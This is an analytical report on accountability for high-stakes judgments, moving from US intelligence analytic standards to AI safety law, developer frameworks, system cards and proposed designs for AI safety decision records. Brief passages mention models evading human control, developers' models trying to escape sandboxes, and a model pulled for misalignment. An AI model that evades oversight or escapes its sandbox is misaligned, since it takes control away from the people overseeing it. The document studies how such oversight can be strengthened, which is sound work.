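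According to Tetlock and Mellers, agencies learn to protect themselves by making forecasts that nobody can prove wrong. Their invented example is an estimate that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its existing policy, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp turn toward confrontation or conciliation. Its writers could claim to have been right whether North Korea changed nothing, attacked Seoul or opened its economy. Readers also interpret such words very differently and cannot tell whether "quite possible" means a one-in-ten or a seven-in-ten chance.

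Tetlock and Mellers propose that analysts give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events and be scored over many forecasts. One objection is that many important events are unique, so no record of similar cases can show that a 90% forecast was too high. They accept that a single forecast proves little unless the analyst said 0% or 100%, but an agency can check its analysts' calibration over hundreds of forecasts.

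Managers could also manipulate the scores. In their National Academies chapter, Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, because they received bonuses only if earnings rose from year to year. A manager of analysts could similarly raise an average score by adding easy questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix on a summer day.

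Politicians may not want clear scores either. If they said how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one missed attack, they would be admitting that they accept some risk of an attack. Few would admit this about a radiological bomb in an American city, but refusing to accept any risk of missing one would mean accepting an unlimited number of false alarms.

The argument about ping-pong is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers do not measure how much evidence agencies demanded before and after each scandal. They also stress that nobody knows how much better the forecasts could become. If analysts already extract nearly all the useful information in the evidence, stronger accountability for accuracy can only replace one kind of mistake with the other.

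### Written standards for analysis

US intelligence agencies responded to their failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq mostly with process accountability. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that working analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate, on the assumption that following procedures leads to accuracy.

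A simple model of pay in Tetlock and Mellers's chapter suggests why analysts may like this arrangement. An analyst produces output worth a + e, where a is effort and e is luck, and earns a salary s plus a bonus at rate b:

w = s + b(a + e)

Under pure process accountability, the analyst's pay does not depend on output (b is zero), so luck cannot affect it. If b is 0.5 and luck can raise or lower output by 10 units, it can raise or lower pay by 5. Analysts who think the world is hard to predict should therefore prefer a fixed salary for following the rules. The government's interest is less clear. It wants to reward skill and not luck, but when events are unpredictable it may be tempted to shift blame for mistakes onto the analysts.

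The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and replaced in 2015. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, is responsible for it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available intelligence. It also sets nine "tradecraft standards" for written products. Analysts must:

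- describe the quality of their sources
- explain their uncertainty
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgments
- consider alternatives
- show why the analysis matters to its readers
- argue logically
- explain whether a judgment has changed
- judge accurately
- use visual material where it helps

Several provisions address problems that accountability can cause. To discourage conformity, the directive forbids analysts to shape an assessment for a particular audience or policy. An ombudsman hears complaints about political pressure, usually after analysts have tried their own agency's procedures. To discourage defensive bolstering, the directive warns against letting earlier judgments constrain new ones too much. Analysts must also say whether a major judgment is new, changed or consistent with earlier analysis. Because this rule covers unchanged judgments too, it does not single out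 analysts who change their minds.

Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The directive also defines probability terms as numerical ranges, including 20% to 45% for "unlikely", 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". This removes much of the vagueness that Tetlock and Mellers complained about, but the ranges are still wide enough to make scoring imprecise. If an event that an analyst called "likely" happens, the Brier score is 0.08 if the analyst meant 80% and about 0.41 if the analyst meant 55%.

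Written standards do not prevent disputes over who has met them. In February 2026, the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports after an advisory board from outside the intelligence agencies reviewed hundreds. The agency said it was removing bias and restoring objectivity. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an opinion article by a former intelligence officer in The Contrarian, also appeals to objectivity. It argues that the three reports the CIA published in redacted form met professional standards, and that withdrawing them could teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. If analysts draw that lesson, they will be writing for an audience whose views they know, whatever the directive requires.

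### Whether following the standards predicts accuracy

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, explains how agencies check compliance with tradecraft standards. An ODNI group takes a random sample of products each year. Two evaluators separately grade each product from 0 to 3 on the standards, then agree on a grade, which a third evaluator reviews. They grade every standard except accuracy, because it is so hard to establish.

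The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar system, in which analysts grade products from other divisions. It reports the results only in aggregate, so the grades can guide training but do little to make an individual analyst feel accountable. In 2010, a senior agency official reported that compliance with the standards had steadily improved. The improvement could mean that the agency's analysis had become more accurate, or only that its analysts had learned what the evaluators looked for.

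*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports experiments on two assumptions behind the directive, that evaluators can apply its standards consistently and that the resulting grades agree with experts' views of good reasoning. The evaluations were at least fairly reliable, and even novices' grades correlated at least moderately with experts' judgments of the same reports. Training could improve both results substantially. The researchers left a third assumption, that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments, for a later study.

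Consistent grades usually require several evaluators. In another experiment, 15 people used criteria based on the directive to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual grades were unreliable even after training, but averages across evaluators had good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended using at least three people. If one evaluator's grades have a reliability of 0.4, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67. ODNI's system also uses three people, but two discuss their grades and the third reviews the result, so their opinions are not fully independent.

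Tetlock and Mellers called the intelligence agencies' reliance on process standards a massive institutional bet. They proposed checking whether analysts whose supervisors rate their methods highly go on to make more accurate forecasts. Such a check would need care, because supervisors may give better ratings to analysts they agree with. They also found no evidence that the structured techniques taught to analysts to reduce bias did so.

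Riehle recounts how agencies have tried to measure accuracy separately. In 1951, British evaluators reviewed 36 assessments of Communist intentions and judged 25 correct, 3 incorrect and 8 "not yet proved incorrect", a success rate of 89% among the 28 settled cases. But the assessments missed the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean invasion of South Korea, and the evaluators admitted that some judgments were equivocal enough to leave a wide margin for error. American officials who tried something similar from 1955 onward gave up on calculating a "batting average".

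Mandel and Barnes (2014) had more success scoring the forecasts of Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. They examined more than 1,500 forecasts and had outside experts help decide what had happened. According to Riehle, in 5% of cases the analysts wrongly predicted that an event would not happen, and in 7% they wrongly predicted that it would, though only about 80% of forecasts were clear enough to check. The analysts also tended to be underconfident, especially about forecasts that mattered more for policy. Fear of blame could explain this caution, but the study did not vary accountability. It does show that an agency can score much of its analysts' work if they state their forecasts clearly.

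A 2016 ODNI review of products from the Office of Naval Intelligence assessed both accuracy and compliance with the other standards. It found that 87% of forward-looking judgments across the intelligence agencies tested accurate, compared with about 56% in the naval office's products. It also classed 45% of judgments as unclear. The review reported accuracy separately from the other standards, so a product-by-product comparison would be needed to show whether better-graded products are also more accurate. Even if they are, the reason might be that skilled analysts are better at both forecasting and writing. Similarly, the behaviours rewarded in the forecasting tournament may have accompanied accuracy without causing it. To test whether the standards improve accuracy, an agency would have to randomly assign some analysts to stricter enforcement and compare their later forecasts with those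 of other analysts.

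## What AI developers must record about safety decisions

California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to publish how they manage severe risks and to summarise what their assessments found, but they do not require the people who made a safety decision to write down their reasons. None of the three states has an equivalent of the directive that sets out how US intelligence analysts should write up a judgment. The EU asks for a fuller account, as do some developers in their own rules.

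### State laws in the US

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

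The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model evading human control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. This does not clearly include a model helping an amateur who directs the attack. The AI team's question about the power network may therefore matter under these laws mainly because it comes up under the company's own rules.

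California's law, SB 53, came first. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews assessments when deciding whether to release a model. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally.

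If the company redacts part of a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The section sets no retention period for test logs, drafts or private estimates, which a reader would need to tell an explanation from a rationalisation. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

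The deadline for the transparency report depends on when the model is released, not on when the decision is made. If the AI team decides on Tuesday and the company releases the model three weeks later, someone can write the summary on the last morning. That would be post-decision accountability, because the only task left would be to explain why the release is safe.

A developer that withholds a model does not have to produce a transparency report. If it keeps using the model internally, the state may receive a summary, but the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law. The public therefore sees reasons for releasing models but rarely for withholding them, so it cannot judge how often a developer raises a false alarm.

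New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The duties closely follow California's, but the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's must describe how the company "approaches" it. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for reasons, or for earlier records, without passing another law.

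Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor each year until 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the findings. These rules should make the auditor less likely to favour one answer, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can see whatever material is reasonably necessary, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and can restrict note-taking.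 The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also list everyone who took part in the audit. The law does not require the people who assessed the model to put their names to anything. If students graded their own essays more modestly because they were identifiable, Illinois has applied that pressure to the auditors but not to the model's assessors, whose judgment matters most.

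The audit covers compliance, so it is a form of process accountability. An auditor could approve the AI team's work because the team ran every test the company had promised, even if it misread the results. The auditor must explain any material deviation from the law's requirements and the reasons for it, possibly many months later. If nobody wrote the reasons down at the time, the company will have to reconstruct them.

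All three laws also require reports of serious incidents. California allows 15 days, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. It does not have to include the company's earlier judgment that the model was safe to release, so officials may learn how that decision turned out without learning how the company reached it.

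The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption gives a company a reason to keep dated evidence of what it knew, since it may later have to show that a mistaken summary was reasonable when written. The company's lawyers may also have a reason to keep doubts out of writing, because a recorded doubt could make a confident summary look misleading.

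### The European code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the duties it covers would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs the code writes a framework that describes and justifies its criteria for accepting a risk. It tests its models at chosen points during development and completes a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. It must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this report is also due before the model goes on the market.

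In the Model Report, a company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. The AI team might have to write that its conclusion depends on attackers being unable to give the model extra time. No other legal text comes as close to requiring the team's Friday record. A company can still write the report after making up its mind, but having to list what would overturn a decision makes it harder to defend that decision blindly. However, a team that wanted to protect its decision could list only remote possibilities.

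For risks that a company sorts into tiers, the code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Someone could later check these estimates against what happened, as Tetlock and Mellers proposed for intelligence forecasts. However, the estimates concern the timing of future capabilities, not whether a particular model is safe.

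Companies must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The chapter's preamble says they should not wait for a serious incident before collecting information about its causes, because by then the information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". The reasons for a decision could be lost in the same way. Companies must also record how and why they changed their framework, with a version number and date, but this rule does not cover drafts of a judgment about a model.

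In Tetlock's theory, people are more likely to respond to these demands with self-criticism if they respect the reader. If a developer's team thinks nobody at the AI Office can follow its test results, it has less reason to look for weaknesses that only an expert would notice. The chairs praised the office's early recruits but wanted it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and change how it hires technical experts.

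### The White House accord and companies' own rules

In September 2026, several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could have all three without requiring written reasons for any particular decision.

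Developers' own rules are voluntary at first, but New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The fines make a company's promises more credible, but also give it a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

Under version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report explains how the models' capabilities, the ways people could misuse them and the company's safeguards relate to one another, and assesses the overall risk. Outside experts review the reasoning in some circumstances. The regular schedule prevents the company from reporting only when it has good news, but a report may come out weeks before or after the decision a reader wants to understand.

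OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties the writing more closely to the decision. Staff write a report on whether a model has reached a capability threshold and, if it has, a second report on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The staff therefore write before the leaders commit to a decision, but they may know which answer the leaders hope for.

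When a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls for a safety case, which a company body reviews before general release. The writing therefore also comes before the formal decision. But its writers have to argue that the model is acceptably safe, so they start with a conclusion to support.

### How the duties compare

None of these texts sorts its duties by the reader's preferences, the timing or the standard of judgment. The following classification is therefore partly interpretation, especially on how much the writers know about what the reader wants to hear:

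| Duty | Reader | Does the writer know the preferred answer? | When the writing happens | What the reader judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (three states) | Public, officials | Readers differ | Before most of the decisions it governs | Method |
| Transparency report (three states) | Public | Readers differ | By release, often after the decision | Method, from a summary |
| Internal-use summary (three states) | State agency | Mostly not | Usually every three months | Method, from a summary |
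| Incident report (three states) | State agency | Mostly not | After the incident | Outcome |
| Annual audit (Illinois) | Auditor | Should not | Often months after the decision | Method |
| Framework (EU) | AI Office | Partly | Before most of the decisions it governs | Method, though time can test its forecasts |
| Model Report (EU) | AI Office | Partly | Before market release, possibly after the decision | Method |
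| External audit (White House accord) | Auditor | Depends on the auditor | Unclear | Probably method |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Public, sometimes outside experts | Readers differ | Every three to six months | Method |
| Capability and safeguards reports (OpenAI) | Advisers, company leaders | Often | Before the leaders decide | Method |
| Safety case (Google DeepMind) | Company review body | Often | Before general release | Method |

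Most of the duties that require a written record before the decision are internal, so the writers probably know what their readers want. Duties to report to outside readers, whose preferences are harder to guess, tend to apply later. Tetlock expects the most self-criticism when people know before deciding that they will have to justify the decision to an audience whose views they don't know. None of the duties in the table reliably meets both conditions.

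Only incident reports start from an outcome. They can reveal that a company wrongly released a dangerous model, but not that it wrongly withheld a harmless one, because withholding a harmless model causes no incident. Companies that learn mainly from incidents may therefore come to withhold more harmless models, as intelligence agencies can raise more false alarms after missing a threat.

The state laws also do not require a company's assessments to mention disagreement. The closest provisions are whistleblower protections, which New York's law lacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In Illinois, a large developer must give employees who work on serious safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously. It must also update those employees every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

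This procedure is for employees who believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger. A member of the AI team who privately doubts that the model is below the threshold is not alleging either, so the doubt can go unrecorded once the team has agreed on an answer. The European code encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, but it does not list their objections among the things a Model Report must contain.

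### What a published judgment reveals

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, finds that the model reached one weapons threshold but not a higher one. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) addressed the same two thresholds for earlier models, and it shows how much of the reasoning a system card can contain.

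At that time, a model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reached the higher one if it could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately well-funded states. In one test for the lower threshold, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average (±13 points), and those helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points).

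Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by about 2.5. Anthropic had roughly estimated that multiplying them by 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Although the result was below 2.8, Anthropic called it borderline, partly because of feedback from expert testers. It adopted stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them, though it did rule out the higher threshold.

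These figures let a reader check whether the caution was reasonable. If one takes the margins at face value, the true ratio could lie almost anywhere between these two extremes:

Lowest: (63 − 13) / (25 + 13) = 1.3

Highest: (63 + 13) / (25 − 13) = 6.3

This range includes both of Anthropic's limits, so the test alone could not settle the question. The company had to make a judgment, which the card describes in much less detail. The card does not give a probability that the model had reached either threshold, or show how much weight the company gave the expert testers' feedback. A reader can't tell whether that feedback changed anyone's mind or supported a decision the company had already made. A developer that wanted to avoid the stricter protections could have pointed to the same 2.5 and said it was within the acceptable limit.

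*System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports how many people disagreed about a different threshold, which is a rarer kind of evidence. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Eleven thought this unlikely even after three months of work on getting more out of the model, three thought it likely after that work, and two thought the model could already do it.

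Anthropic then contacted the five respondents who had given the more worrying answers. Several of them had given other answers in the survey that seemed inconsistent with those. According to the card, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, thought the model was less capable. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

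Publishing the original split was useful because the conclusion alone would have suggested that everyone agreed from the start. Checking the inconsistent answers was also sensible, but the card does not describe similar conversations with the other eleven, some of whom may have misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. Because only the worried answers were checked, the number of people who thought the model had reached the threshold could fall but not rise. The checks also showed those five which answer would lead their employer to ask questions. They may have corrected a mistake, or they may have moved toward the answer they thought the company preferred.

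## Designing records of AI safety decisions

Judging people on results worked well in the forecasting tournament, where clear answers arrived within months. Catastrophes caused by AI models are much rarer, so a developer with a clean record may only have been lucky. Suppose a careful developer releases models that each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one releases models that each have a 5% chance. The chances that ten releases in a row go well are:

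Careful developer: 0.995¹⁰ = 95%

Careless developer: 0.95¹⁰ = 60%

An observer who starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless should be only 61% sure it is careful after ten safe releases (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)).

Scoring predictions of catastrophe hardly helps. If nothing goes wrong, an evaluator who gave a release a 5% chance of catastrophe gets a Brier score of 0.005, and one who said 0% gets a perfect 0. An evaluator who always answered 0% would therefore have the best possible score until a catastrophe happened.

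Research on accountability suggests ways to improve decision records. Its participants were mostly students, forecasters, auditors and judges, so applying the findings to people deciding whether to release an AI model takes some inference.

### Scoring nearer predictions

A developer can ask its evaluators to predict things it will find out within a few months. Suppose two members of the AI team, Ana and Ben, make four predictions before the team decides about the model:

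| Prediction | Ana | Ben | Did it happen? | Ana's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers will get the model to complete one of the longest tasks within 30 days | 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Someone will bypass the main safeguard within 90 days | 75% | 30% | Yes | 0.125 | 0.98 |
| Tripling the model's time will raise its success rate by at least 10 points | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.18 | 0.02 |
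| Outside testers will find a dangerous skill that the team's tests missed within 90 days | 30% | 5% | No | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Average | | | | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Ben would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.5. He was most wrong about the longest tasks and the safeguard, and the case for releasing the model depends heavily on both.

Luck still matters a lot with four questions. If Ana's probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, Ben would get the better score about 32% of the time. With forty questions of the same kinds, he would do so about 1% of the time. A team that judges a few models a year would therefore need to make many predictions about each.

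Developers already do some of the work needed to settle such questions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from inside its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it trains and tests models. Evaluators could predict each month whether any attempt will succeed.

Testers can also examine a model that the company has withheld. If the model keeps failing the longest tasks even with generous time, the team learns that it may have raised a false alarm, which it could not learn from incident reports. The team can agree in advance to reopen its decision if testers complete one of those tasks. In earlier research, similar rules helped managers abandon failing investments.

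We don't know whether people who predict testers' findings well also judge catastrophic risk well. Testers work for a few weeks under contract, while an attacker might spend a year on one target. Evaluators could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions or limiting the testers' access, so someone else should write the questions and determine the outcomes.

### Safety cases and their critics

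Many judgments in a decision record will never be scored, so readers also need to judge the reasoning. A safety case is one way to set out that reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

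In its safety case, the AI team might claim that the model is safe enough to release to vetted customers. It could support this with two narrower claims, that an amateur would need the model to complete the longest tasks, and that the model can't complete them in the time an amateur could give it. Each claim needs evidence, and the team has test results on the model's failures but perhaps nothing on how much time an amateur could give it. Such a gap is easier to notice in a safety case than in a page of continuous prose.

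Reviewing a safety case is a form of process accountability, but writing one means arguing for a conclusion. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research as evidence that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

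Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a "paperwork" exercise, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and they wrote the safety case to confirm that assumption.

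MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on managing risk, and he suggested calling them "risk cases".

Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety reports seeing no systematic bias. The contributor notes that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to regulators who require safety cases and to civil aerospace regulators,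 and that assessors treat the arguments in much the same way. This is one person's impression, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both regulatory systems equally.

One proposed remedy is to require counter-arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 (2020), for example, has authors look for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might fail, and answer them. Another is to have someone independent challenge the argument, since people judge arguments more critically when they think someone else wrote them.

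Experiments on defensive bolstering make Leveson's criticism plausible, but they do not show how much harm safety cases do. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same faulty system. One group would argue that the system is safe, the other would look for ways it could fail, and the researchers would count how many faults each group found.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that critics also complain that safety cases express uncertainty badly and depend on a good regulatory culture. Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a whole argument from the strength of its parts. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any of these methods gives trustworthy results, because their proponents usually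 offer one plausible example instead of an experiment. Scoring Ana's and Ben's predictions avoids this problem, but it tests only claims that events can show to be true or false.

Research on safety cases for AI is more recent. Goemans and colleagues (2024) proposed a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The template starts from ways the model could do harm, derives test tasks from them and connects the results to the main claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reconsiders the foundations of such work in light of how other industries use safety cases.

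AI companies may also lack people who know that practice, even if they copy the format of a safety case. David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches before he resigned in 2026. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there who had experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

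### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from grades on its attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training, not the use or release of the finished model.

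Under OpenAI's proposal, a second person independently challenges the safety case in a written dissent, looking for weaknesses and giving a separate assessment of the risk, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in the Chinese financial press. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants performance reviews to reflect this.

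Research supports some of these choices. The dissent comes before the leaders decide, and the leader in charge answers for both reasoning and results, much like the tournament forecasters under hybrid accountability. But a person assigned to dissent may do less good than one who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that groups came up with more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. The writers may also know what the leaders want, and a team asking to continue a run has already spent a lot of time and money on it.

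The value of several vetoes depends on how independently the leaders judge. Suppose any one of three leaders can veto a run, and each would block 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones. If they judged independently, together they would block 94% of unsafe runs (1 − 0.4³) and 27% of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). Three people who read the same document and attend the same meeting will tend to miss the same dangers, so the real gain would be smaller.

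The guidelines also call for storing transcripts of what AI agents do so that nobody can alter them. Developers could store their staff's estimates and drafts in the same way. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would also give evaluators more outcomes to predict, because attempts are probably far more common than disasters.

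By November 2026, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases, and that its new requirements were slowing releases but gave it more confidence to proceed. The delays are a drawback and may show that people take the requirements seriously, but they do not show that the company's judgments have become more accurate.

### Two records of one decision

Suppose the AI company has already scheduled the model's release, and the head of product asks for the record by Friday. The team writes:

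"The model failed all of the longest tasks. We considered the gains from extra time and concluded that they do not affect this result. The model is below the threshold."

Even if every sentence in the record is true, a reader cannot tell whether anyone disagreed, how sure the team was, or whether it considered the gains before or after reaching its conclusion.

Now suppose the company sets no release date until the review is over. Before testing starts, the team learns that an outside reviewer, whose opinion of the model nobody knows, will read its record. Before seeing any results, the four members privately estimate the probability that the model is below the threshold at 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%. They also write that a gain of more than 10 points from extra time would worry them. The gain turns out to be 15 points, and their estimates fall to 70%, 65%, 60% and 35%. This team writes:

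"Three of us think the model is probably below the threshold. Ana disagrees, because an attacker could leave it running for a week. We have no evidence about how many attackers could afford this. We will reopen the decision if outside testers complete one of the longest tasks within 30 days. Our four estimates of the chance of this are 60%, 35%, 25% and 20%."

Both teams could make the same decision, and the first could even be right where the second is wrong. But the second record lets a reader see that the results changed people's minds, ask Ana about her objection, and check the predictions a month later. Research supports its features to different degrees:

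| Feature of the second record | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Dated estimates from before the results | Students misremembered their earlier estimates after learning what had happened | Readers of the record will be better able to spot a rationalisation |
| The team expects a review before it sees results | Students who knew in advance predicted personality answers more accurately, though later experiments on other tasks found no such gain | Specialists will read test results more carefully |
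| A reviewer whose view is unknown | Students facing an unknown listener thought in more complex ways | The team will find real flaws, and not just write a more balanced record |
| Named dissent | Groups benefited more from real disagreement than from a devil's advocate | People will still dissent when their names go on the record |
| Predictions with deadlines | Tournament forecasters judged on results were more accurate than those judged on method | The benefit will survive with fewer questions and slower answers |

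Recommending that dissenters be named is the riskiest of these inferences. Students who signed their self-assessments rated themselves more modestly, and an evaluator who has to sign a lone objection may likewise soften it. Collecting private estimates first helps, because the record then shows that somebody answered 35% even if that person prefers not to be named.

### Objections

Lawyers could use a written doubt against the company. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. The motion, quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled*, relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, including that it does not fully know how its product works. Those admissions concerned AI in general, while an internal note that one evaluator in four thought a particular model was over the threshold would be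 much more specific and probably more damaging.

Evaluators who expect a lawsuit may therefore write for the company's lawyers, whose preferences are easy to guess. It is unclear how much AI evaluators already hold back for this reason. Recording too little would make it harder for a company to rely on the state laws' good-faith exemption. Governments could give safety records some legal protection. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially and receive limited protection from penalties. But this protection could keep evidence of negligence from people an AI model has harmed.

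Another objection is that reviewers don't stay unknown for long. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators who work on site can hear doubts that staff never write down, but staff also learn what the evaluators look for and which answers they tend to favour.

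OpenAI signed its first agreements with four outside organisations in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may make employees more candid with Apollo, but the public will learn less of what they say.

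Replacing reviewers regularly would make their preferences harder to guess, though each new group would need time to understand the models. A company could also choose the reviewer at random after the team has finished its record. This works only if the possible reviewers disagree, because a team that knows they all favour caution can still write its record to suit them.

Reviewers can say what good evidence looks like without revealing which conclusion they prefer. But *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* warns that detailed rules can turn process accountability into a bureaucratic ritual. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a range from rules that specify every step to open questions that let people choose their own method. Its researchers aimed for the middle. A decision record could do the same by requiring estimates, objections and a few predictions,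 while letting the team decide which tests suit the model.

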